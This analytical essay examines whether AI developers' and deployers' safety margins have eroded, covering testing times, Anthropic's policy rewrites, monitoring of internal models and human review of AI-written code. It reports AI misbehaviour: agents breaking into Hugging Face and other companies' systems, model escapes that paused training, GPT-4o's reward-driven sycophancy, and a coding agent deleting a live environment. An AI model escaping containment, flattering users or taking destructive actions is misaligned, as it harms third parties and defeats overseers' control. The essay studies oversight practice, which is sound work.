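Safety margins at these companies could also have shrunk without any change in practice. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or hacking, even without safeguards. By September 2026 it had rated Astra Critical for hacking. A developer that used the same safeguards and the same number of testing days for both generations would have been much less protected the second time. Rasmussen described organisations moving toward a boundary, but the boundary also moves toward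 AI developers as their models become more capable.

### Time for testing

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk on a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.

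In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to do work that had once taken months. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. METR, which also tested o3 before release, wrote that it did so in a relatively short time. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI published its updated Preparedness Framework within days of the Financial Times report.

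GPT-4's six months included training the model to behave better, while GPT-4o's week covered only tests for catastrophic risk, so the 96% drop from one to the other isn't a like-for-like comparison. GPT-4o was also a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been, so there was less new to test.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies faster testing on the grounds that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower "deep dives". This justification concerns the release schedule. A comparison showing that the automated tests find what the longer ones found would be better evidence of learning, but the announcement contains none. A tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. This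 is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, a week of the same tests would have missed them.

A short test may be reasonable for a small update, but when releases are frequent, a dozen small updates can add up to a much more capable model that nobody has tested at length. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) guarded against this by measuring change from the last fully assessed model rather than the last release. It required a new assessment when "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold, or when six months of other improvements had accumulated. Three updates that each raised effective compute by 60% would therefore together trigger an assessment.

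Anthropic had already loosened one part of that rule. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, and that October it doubled the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that the longer interval would prevent rushed ones. The change looks like the stretched maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines, but the fourfold trigger stayed in force and Anthropic's reason was about test quality. Anthropic published that reason only after it had missed the deadline, which weakens it somewhat.

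The same revision removed an explicit safety margin. Anthropic's tests were originally supposed to ensure that a model that passed could be scaled up sixfold before it reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict it. It replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts. Dropping a buffer that nobody could measure may have reduced protection only slightly, but it left outsiders with no fixed figure for judging later changes.

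The figures from 2026 aren't comparable with the earlier figures for days per release. OpenAI took 25 days to settle Astra's rating, longer than the week for GPT-4o, but those days concerned one capability of an unusually dangerous model. METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 came only after the model's release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months and asks any outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The policy doesn't require the company to wait for those comments before releasing a model.

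Some tests also take so long that a newer model comes out before they finish. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Testing can therefore fall behind the newest model even when a developer hasn't shortened any tests.

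The evidence that OpenAI cut testing time between 2023 and 2025 is fairly good, even though most of it comes from anonymous staff and testers. It is unclear whether the cut was drift. The people who spoke to reporters knew that the tests were short, and someone had set the launch dates, so at least some of the decisions look more like risks people knowingly took under pressure than like erosion nobody noticed. Anthropic openly changed its policy to lengthen its interval, and there is some evidence of learning.

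### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security and that security was not ready. It could use temporary measures only if they gave the same level of assurance. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

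The new policy still requires delays in some circumstances. These are listed in an appendix on competitors that was already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The table compares the two policies for a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research before the company's safeguards are ready.

| Competitors' position | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
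|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Pause | Delay while Anthropic keeps a significant lead |
| All those with such models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| One with such a model has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No delay required |
| Anthropic can't tell | Pause | Anthropic uses its judgement |

The burden of proof has moved, as it did the night before the *Challenger* launch. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed evidence about a competitor before it could relax its safeguards. The new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful. Evidence about other companies' secret projects is scarce, so the default matters a great deal. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a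 much weaker commitment than promising to pause.

The earlier promise had an exception, which the rewrite turned into something close to the normal rule. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

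Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, government action had been slow, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". It also argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

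The best rival explanation is that Anthropic dropped an expensive promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, and that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Legal risk may also discourage precise promises. Scott cites a lawyer's warning in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that a company can face a deceptive-marketing claim if it breaks an overly specific safety promise.

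Anthropic's reasons include competition, so the two explanations overlap. Under either one, the February rewrite was an open policy change that removed a guarantee, not drift. Anthropic described a quieter alternative, defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI considers honesty about such constraints better than commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

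### Smaller amendments in both directions

Drift is more likely to show up in minor amendments than in a widely reported rewrite. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand. The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company activated that level for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

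Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat its safeguards than through theft by an employee. This argument concerns the hazard itself, and it may well be right. But a company that could not meet the old standard in time would also have had reason to look for such an argument, and nothing public shows whether the argument or the need for it came first.

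The threshold for automated research also changed at a sensitive moment. Under the 2025 policy, a model crossed it if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 could not, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the rewrite replaced that threshold. In the July version of the policy, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation.

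July's amendment also clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research twice as fast while other sources of progress slowed by half, because the overall pace would stay the same. The company reasons that the threshold should mark the point at which AI progress starts to accelerate itself. That is coherent, but it means that much research could be automated before the strictest rules apply. Those rules may already matter in practice. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic had activated part of the policy by November.

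Other amendments made the policy stricter. Since February 2026 it has required Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, and these must cover certain models the company uses only internally. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps govern the company, the power to demand external review and approve the reviewers. Both the board and the trust must approve a decision to go ahead if a major part of the justification is that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters almost three months ahead of its target date.

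Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its policy, which counts against simple drift, since drift should mostly run one way. But since May 2025, the changes that loosened the policy have mostly affected what Anthropic must do before it proceeds, while those that tightened it have mostly affected what the company must report and who may check it. Reporting can reveal a thin safety margin, but somebody still has to act on it. The minor amendments are the best candidates for drift, but Anthropic logged and explained each one, so whether it has drifted remains undetermined.

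### OpenAI's clause on competitors, and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted its own exception, which says it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

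OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's footnote of the time in two respects. It applied only once a competitor had released a system, whereas Anthropic could act on a threat it expected soon. OpenAI also set a minimum for its own safeguards, which Anthropic did not. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported criticism of the clause, and Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded to it.

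The test of overall risk is the weak point. If one developer's careless release created a 10% chance of disaster, and four others each added two percentage points by relaxing their safeguards, the risk would rise to about 18%, though each of the four could truthfully call its own contribution small. The departments that used up the *Herald of Free Enterprise*'s stability made the same kind of calculation, except that AI companies can read each other's policies.

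The 2025 framework also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. Fortune described the change as turning required testing into a voluntary consideration. Some of this coverage later returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published to show how it meets Californian and European legal requirements, and which includes harmful manipulation among its risks.

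Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the first results on Astra. It was also adding expensive monitoring, so its practice had become stricter in at least that respect. Its staffing is harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

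Google DeepMind tightened its rules in September 2025. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. The framework also warns that one developer's security measures provide much less benefit if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. This is the same concern about competitors, but Google DeepMind still tightened its rules for internal use.

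OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's revisions are both open policy changes. OpenAI has announced conditions for using its clause, and using it quietly would break the company's own rules. This makes the clause easier to check than an informal understanding that the company will match its competitors.

### Why a public rewrite is different

When a company changes a safety rule in public, employees, customers and legislators can compare the old and new versions and object before the rule is needed. Nobody at Alaska Airlines could easily have made such a comparison. A public change also has a date and a stated reason, so people can later check whether the reason was true.

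A developer that goes ahead without safeguards it would once have required has the same reduced safety margin whether or not it announced the change. The revised policy also becomes the standard for judging later conduct. Before February 2026, an Anthropic employee who saw training continue without the required security could have reported a breach of the policy. In some circumstances the same conduct would now comply, leaving no breach to report. A public rewrite can therefore weaken an organisation's warning system just as a slow change in its norms can.

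A company can weaken a safety promise without weakening its practices. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and said it would maintain or improve them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But the change in February removed the assurance that it would act this way when competition made doing so expensive.

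### Safeguards on models inside the companies

In October 2026 Fortune published a warning that developers often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, who said of models inside the companies that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this may have contributed to recent incidents, but did not name any. He and his colleague Sam Manning were speaking to reporters on 29 September, the day after they published a paper whose co-authors included senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

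The claim about missing safeguards came from the briefing, not from that paper, which concerns the future risk that AI could greatly speed up its own development. Readers who assume that the paper's eminent co-authors surveyed the companies' safeguards would give the warning too much weight.

The companies' own statements provide better evidence. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models broke into three companies' systems while running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. These admissions cover particular tests and can't show how often the companies run models this way.

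Removing some safeguards during a test can make the test more accurate. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear less capable than it is, and a thief could remove that training. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore told testers to use versions without such protections. Monitoring doesn't make a model appear less capable, so leaving it off saves computing power and effort without making the test more accurate.

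This would count as drift only if the companies once protected their internal models better. The closest thing to a baseline is Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For internal use and safety testing of models that needed its stronger safeguards, the policy required access controls and monitoring instead of the tests required for general release. But that rule mainly concerned help with weapons and did not clearly cover tests of hacking skill. The companies may never have monitored such tests closely, since they had less reason to when models were too weak to break out of a test environment.

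The evidence therefore suggests that the safety margin was thin from the start, and that better models made it dangerous. Since the incidents, practice has become stricter. OpenAI now describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that its own staff use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment and gives details of monitoring during training and evaluations. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed.

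This is learning, but it is incomplete and came after outsiders were harmed. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Chan also complained that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how their staff have been using the models. The tests may show how the public version behaves but reveal little about the version the company has been using internally for weeks.

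### Releasing a model despite a warning

OpenAI gave an unusually specific explanation of why it ignored a warning about a failed update to GPT-4o. The version it had released by 25 April 2025 flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the one that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

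OpenAI's update did well on the standard tests before launch, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good test results and user feedback. It chose to launch, began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

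The decision illustrates how an acute goal can override a chronic one even without a deadline. OpenAI could measure user approval immediately, while the harm from flattering someone in distress might take months to appear. Production pressure is the obvious rival explanation for the launch, since people keep using a product they like. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether growth targets played any part.

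OpenAI recognised a warning, weighed it and proceeded, so the launch was not drift. It was closer to a gamble, though a mild one, because nobody yet knew how serious the fault was. Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence consisted of testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy. With GPT-5, released that August, the share of sycophantic replies on a test designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, which is good evidence that the company had learned about this particular fault.

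OpenAI's later handling of GPT-4o was less clear-cut. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested. Within days it restored GPT-4o for paying customers, although it had just published figures showing that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. OpenAI made this product decision openly, under pressure from customers, who may have had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o. The episode also shows how hard it is to withdraw a model that people have grown attached to, even after the developer has measured its fault.

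The reports about Claude Opus 4.6 in August 2026 provide much weaker evidence. Scott writes in a newsletter that the model complied with all ten direct requests for explicit content, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Scott also writes that a researcher who reported the problem received only automated replies, and that the model remained available, handling about 1.17 million requests a day. This account is second-hand, with no explanation from Anthropic, and nothing in the company's published record confirms it.

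If the count is right, the fault is real, since a model that complied less than about three-quarters of the time would be unlikely to comply in all ten attempts. But the count doesn't show whether Anthropic knew about the fault at release, whether earlier models behaved better, or whether anyone at the company decided to tolerate it. Explicit content is also a different hazard from the catastrophic ones that safety frameworks cover. The case is undetermined and should carry little weight in a judgement about drift.

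### What developers would have to publish

On the public record, frontier developers have reduced some of their safety margins, but nobody has shown that they did so mainly through drift. Many of the best-documented changes were public decisions. The strongest suspicions of drift concern OpenAI's testing times and the small amendments to Anthropic's policy, and the companies hold the information that would confirm or rule it out.

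For testing, each developer would need to publish when it had a version ready to test, when each test started and ended, and when managers set the launch date. It should also say whether it released the same version it tested, and how many staff hours and how much computing power the tests used. Calendar days alone can mislead, because ten people with automated tools may do more in a week than two people did in a month.

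Knowing when each problem was found would be even more useful. Two developers could each test for ten days and find 20 serious problems, but one might find 18 in the first five days and none in the last two, while the other finds two every day. They could report the same totals, even though the second stopped testing while it was still finding problems as quickly as at the start. Counting the problems found after release as well would show whether shorter tests had missed more than longer ones.

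For written rules, developers would have to disclose when they first proposed an amendment and what evidence they had then. The case for learning would be much stronger if Anthropic's security staff argued for excluding sophisticated insiders long before Opus 4 was ready, but pressure would be the better explanation if the proposal first appeared when the company realised it would miss the standard. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, so the company could publish how often they do and whether rejections become more common near a launch.

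The most informative figures on a developer's internal use of its models would be the share of model activity that monitors covered, how often staff switched off a safeguard, and the reasons they gave. Developers should also report how long a model had been in use inside the company before its safety tests were complete. Figures from before the incidents are needed to tell whether practice had got worse by then, because later improvements can't show this.

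Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but only those made since the previous report, so a series of small reductions could go unnoticed. Comparing each report with the first one, from February 2026, would fix this with little extra work.

Developers may object that some of these figures would help competitors or attackers. Outside assessors could check the sensitive records and publish only the trends. The arrangements OpenAI began in November 2026 already provide for discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication.

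## How deployers' margins shrink

A deployer rarely has any say in how long a developer tests a model. Its own safety margins come from how it uses the model. The three most important are people who review the output, limits on where the system may operate, and the ability to stop the system and keep working without it.

Review becomes less thorough when each reviewer has more output to check, as when an insurer's reviewer goes from spending eight minutes on each letter to spending two. Operating limits widen when a system that has done well on easy cases is given harder ones. An insurer might let a model draft letters about cracked windscreens and, after six months without incident, add letters about injuries, even though those six months are evidence only about windscreen letters. Adding injury letters also makes review less thorough, because they take longer to check.

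The ability to switch a model off is easier to lose without noticing. Suppose an insurer's twelve clerks used to write 240 letters a day, and it keeps only two of them once a model takes over. If it has to switch the model off, those two can write 40 letters a day, and the backlog grows by 200 a day. The insurer can still switch it off, but its managers will put off doing so.

### A company that doubled its code changes

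The best measurements of reduced review come from software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

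Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46%, though the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. Additional working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against engineers splitting up their work to hit the target.

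Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table takes 100 pull requests from early 2025 and the corresponding total of about 310 from the later period, and applies the shares that He and colleagues report to each.

| What happened to the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
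| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers made up for much of the missing human review. Their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%, and by the end the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

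### Would reverts reveal a thinner margin?

If the company had started merging twice as many broken changes per hundred, engineers would probably have had to revert many of them. He and colleagues treat the steady revert figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that hidden problems remain possible.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Bug fixes per developer did grow faster than pull requests overall, rising 2.6-fold compared with 1.8-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, though, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

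Rare faults are a bigger problem for this measure. Suppose engineers revert 1% of changes, and less thorough review lets through one additional serious security flaw in every 2,000 changes. Even if engineers find all of these flaws and revert the changes that introduced them, the revert rate rises only to 1.05%. To have a good chance of telling the two rates apart, researchers would need about 640,000 changes from before the shift and as many from after it, but the company's whole record contained 196,212.

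AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. If newer code is easier to change safely, a steady average could hide worse results in older code.

It is also possible that the margin didn't shrink. An approval without comment may never have caught many faults, and an automated reviewer may find more than a hurried colleague does. The study counts reviews, not the faults they catch, so it can't show whether the margin shrank. Planting defects, as suggested for the ten code reviewers, could show this.

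### More code waiting for people

Most companies want pull requests only as a means to finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting all the kinds of AI coding tool they studied raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, but raised releases of finished software by 30%.

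On those figures, the average release contains a little over twice as many commits as before. Faults are harder to trace in larger releases, which is why DORA's researchers favour small ones.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and the data suggest that one is a poor substitute for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If the two count equally, the model gives

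output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If a firm receives 2.8 times as much code but human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. With 2.8 times as much code and twice the human effort, output rises by 127%.

A manager who wants more releases therefore has little to gain from more code. She can hire reviewers or find a way to need less review, and the second is usually cheaper. Review, the slow step in these figures, may be a safety margin still in place, but it is also where pressure will be greatest. The study can't show whether quality has suffered, because it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

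*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders surveyed at large British and American companies had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools. The figure also has no baseline. A large company that ships software every day will have incidents with or without AI, and once AI writes most of its code, most of its incidents will involve AI somehow.

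### Approving what an agent wants to do

Reviewers can read finished code at their own pace, but a person supervising an AI agent may have to approve dozens of commands in an afternoon while trying to do other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. That rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

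An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one of the agent's requests in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful in their real work. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so people can pay attention when the question seems worth it.

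About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing routine human approval with a classifier that judges each command automatically. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total to only 943. Since the share of dangerous commands that got through fell from 86% to 11%, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many to do the same damage. Removing routine human approval may therefore have widened the safety margin, at least for dangers like those in the test. Anthropic also reports that business teams using the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests, so it has a commercial interest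 in the result. It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Outages at Amazon and at the banks

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour outage followed, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

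Amazon replied that the cause was user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Both accounts can be true. By Amazon's own account, limits on permissions should have contained the mistake but did not. After the outage, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it had not always been required. Kroll and colleagues warn that the technology industry tends to push responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and users. Calling the outage user error may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why one user's error could cause an outage. Amazon's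 leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, though no public evidence connects that goal to this engineer's decision.

Another dispute about Amazon is harder to resolve. In March 2026 its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

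In November 2026 the pressure came from security work itself. AI models were finding software flaws faster than companies could repair them, and attackers with similar models could find them too. Bank of America had 3,000 staff and 1,000 contractors working on repairs. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that month. In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to botched repairs. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

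These companies were weighing one safety risk against another, not simply trading safety for output, because an untested repair can take down a bank's systems and a delayed one leaves them open to attack. The volume of repairs had used up the time they would normally have spent on testing to prevent outages.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber both developed and deployed the driving system it tested on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. It had fitted the system to Volvo cars, each with a human operator who was supposed to take over if necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest public record of how a deployer's margins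 can disappear.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. At about 40 miles an hour, a car covers roughly 330 feet in that time, which is more than enough to stop. The operator was watching a video on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

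Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had removed one safety margin less than five months before the crash, when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. If two operators each looked away a third of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away at once only a ninth of the time. A colleague in the next seat would also make it harder for an operator to watch a video.

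The car also lacked the safety margin of automatic emergency braking. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own system because, Streetsblog USA reports, it was not compatible with the self-driving system at the time. That was reasonable if something else could stop the car in an emergency. But according to Business Insider, Uber's engineers had also disabled their own software's ability to brake hard, citing safety reasons. An emergency stop then depended on the operator, and Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult her job was.

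Other margins had been thin for longer. The Uber unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. It could review video of its operators at work but rarely did. These gaps are evidence of a weak organisation but not of drift, because nothing in the findings suggests Uber had once done better.

The evidence of pressure to deliver comes mainly from journalists. Business Insider, citing half a dozen employees and internal documents, reported that the head of Uber's self-driving unit wanted to impress the company's new chief executive with figures such as miles driven. Days before the crash, a manager warned senior executives by email that the cars were routinely in accidents. According to Fortune (2018), the email said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Executives had little time to act on the email, but the damage had been visible for weeks.

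Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Software that engineers revise after a crash should do well on that crash, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual situation. It does suggest that the fault was fixable and that Uber was testing on public roads before finding it.

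### Waymo's average and its edges

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, has a far better record. According to its own analyses, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A fleet can have a good average safety record and still do badly in unusual conditions. Suppose 2% of its miles involve conditions such as roadworks, and its cars have three times as many injury crashes there as human drivers would. The fleet could still have 80% fewer injury crashes overall if it had about 86% fewer on its other miles. To find such a weakness, Waymo or its regulators would need separate figures for freeways, roadworks and police stops.

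There is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driving record long enough to judge injury rates can be far too short to judge death rates.

An operator that finds a weakness of this kind can keep its cars out of those conditions until it has a fix, and keep running them elsewhere. But it then sells fewer rides, and any company that sells rides has commercial reasons to offer more and faster routes. Managers who can point to a good average may also find it easy to persuade themselves that the restriction is unnecessary.

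### Maven and the school in Minab

Military targeting has the same three margins, but far less is publicly known about them. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Without the military's records, outsiders can't establish why the strike hit a school or whether Maven contributed to it.

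Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Nothing public establishes what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike.

A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours does not prove that nobody could have checked them. The average interval between targets is 86 seconds, but forty teams working in parallel around the clock would have almost an hour for each one. Officers may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

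Early review creates a different risk, because a building's use can change before the strike. Even days of accurate checking would then offer no protection. If something like that happened in Minab, the missing margin may have been a final check of whether the information was still current. Working faster would leave less time for that check.

A human can make the final decision after careful review or after almost none. To judge the pace of review, investigators would need to know when each target went on the list, how old the latest images were, how long the last reviewer spent on it and how many targets reviewers rejected.

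### What deployers see and what developers know

Deployers usually see harm before developers do. A bank knows within minutes that its payments have stopped, while the company that trained the model may hear about it days later or never. But deployers notice harm to themselves more readily than harm to others. If a model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, she may never learn why, so neither she nor the bank reports a fault.

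Deployers also know much less about the model than its developer does. They rarely see how it was trained, which tests it nearly failed or which odd behaviours the developer has learned to expect. The developer can't see what permissions a deployer's engineer has given an agent or which old systems a repair will affect.

The law already gives deployers some responsibility of their own. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires the deployer of a high-risk system, such as a bank that uses a model to score loan applications, to have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep logs. American bank regulators have expected something similar since 2011, when they asked for "effective challenge" of financial models by informed people who didn't build them. Such a challenge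 is hard when a model's developer holds most of the relevant information.

After six good months with an AI system, a deployer may widen the system's limits and let its manual procedure lapse. If the developer then replaces the model, the deployer is relying on the record of a model it no longer uses. It can test the new model on a few hundred of its own past cases before switching, but someone has to check the answers, and the reviewers who could do so are already short of time.

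## Giving up production to keep a margin

A bank whose reviewers have no time to check a replacement model could keep the old one for another month, if the developer still offers it. The bank would go without any improvements in the new model for that month, but it would know what it was switching to. Resilience engineers call it a sacrifice decision when an organisation gives up production now to restore or keep a safety margin. The hospital that gave an anaesthetist a fourth patient could have made such a decision by cancelling a treatment that takes less than ten minutes.

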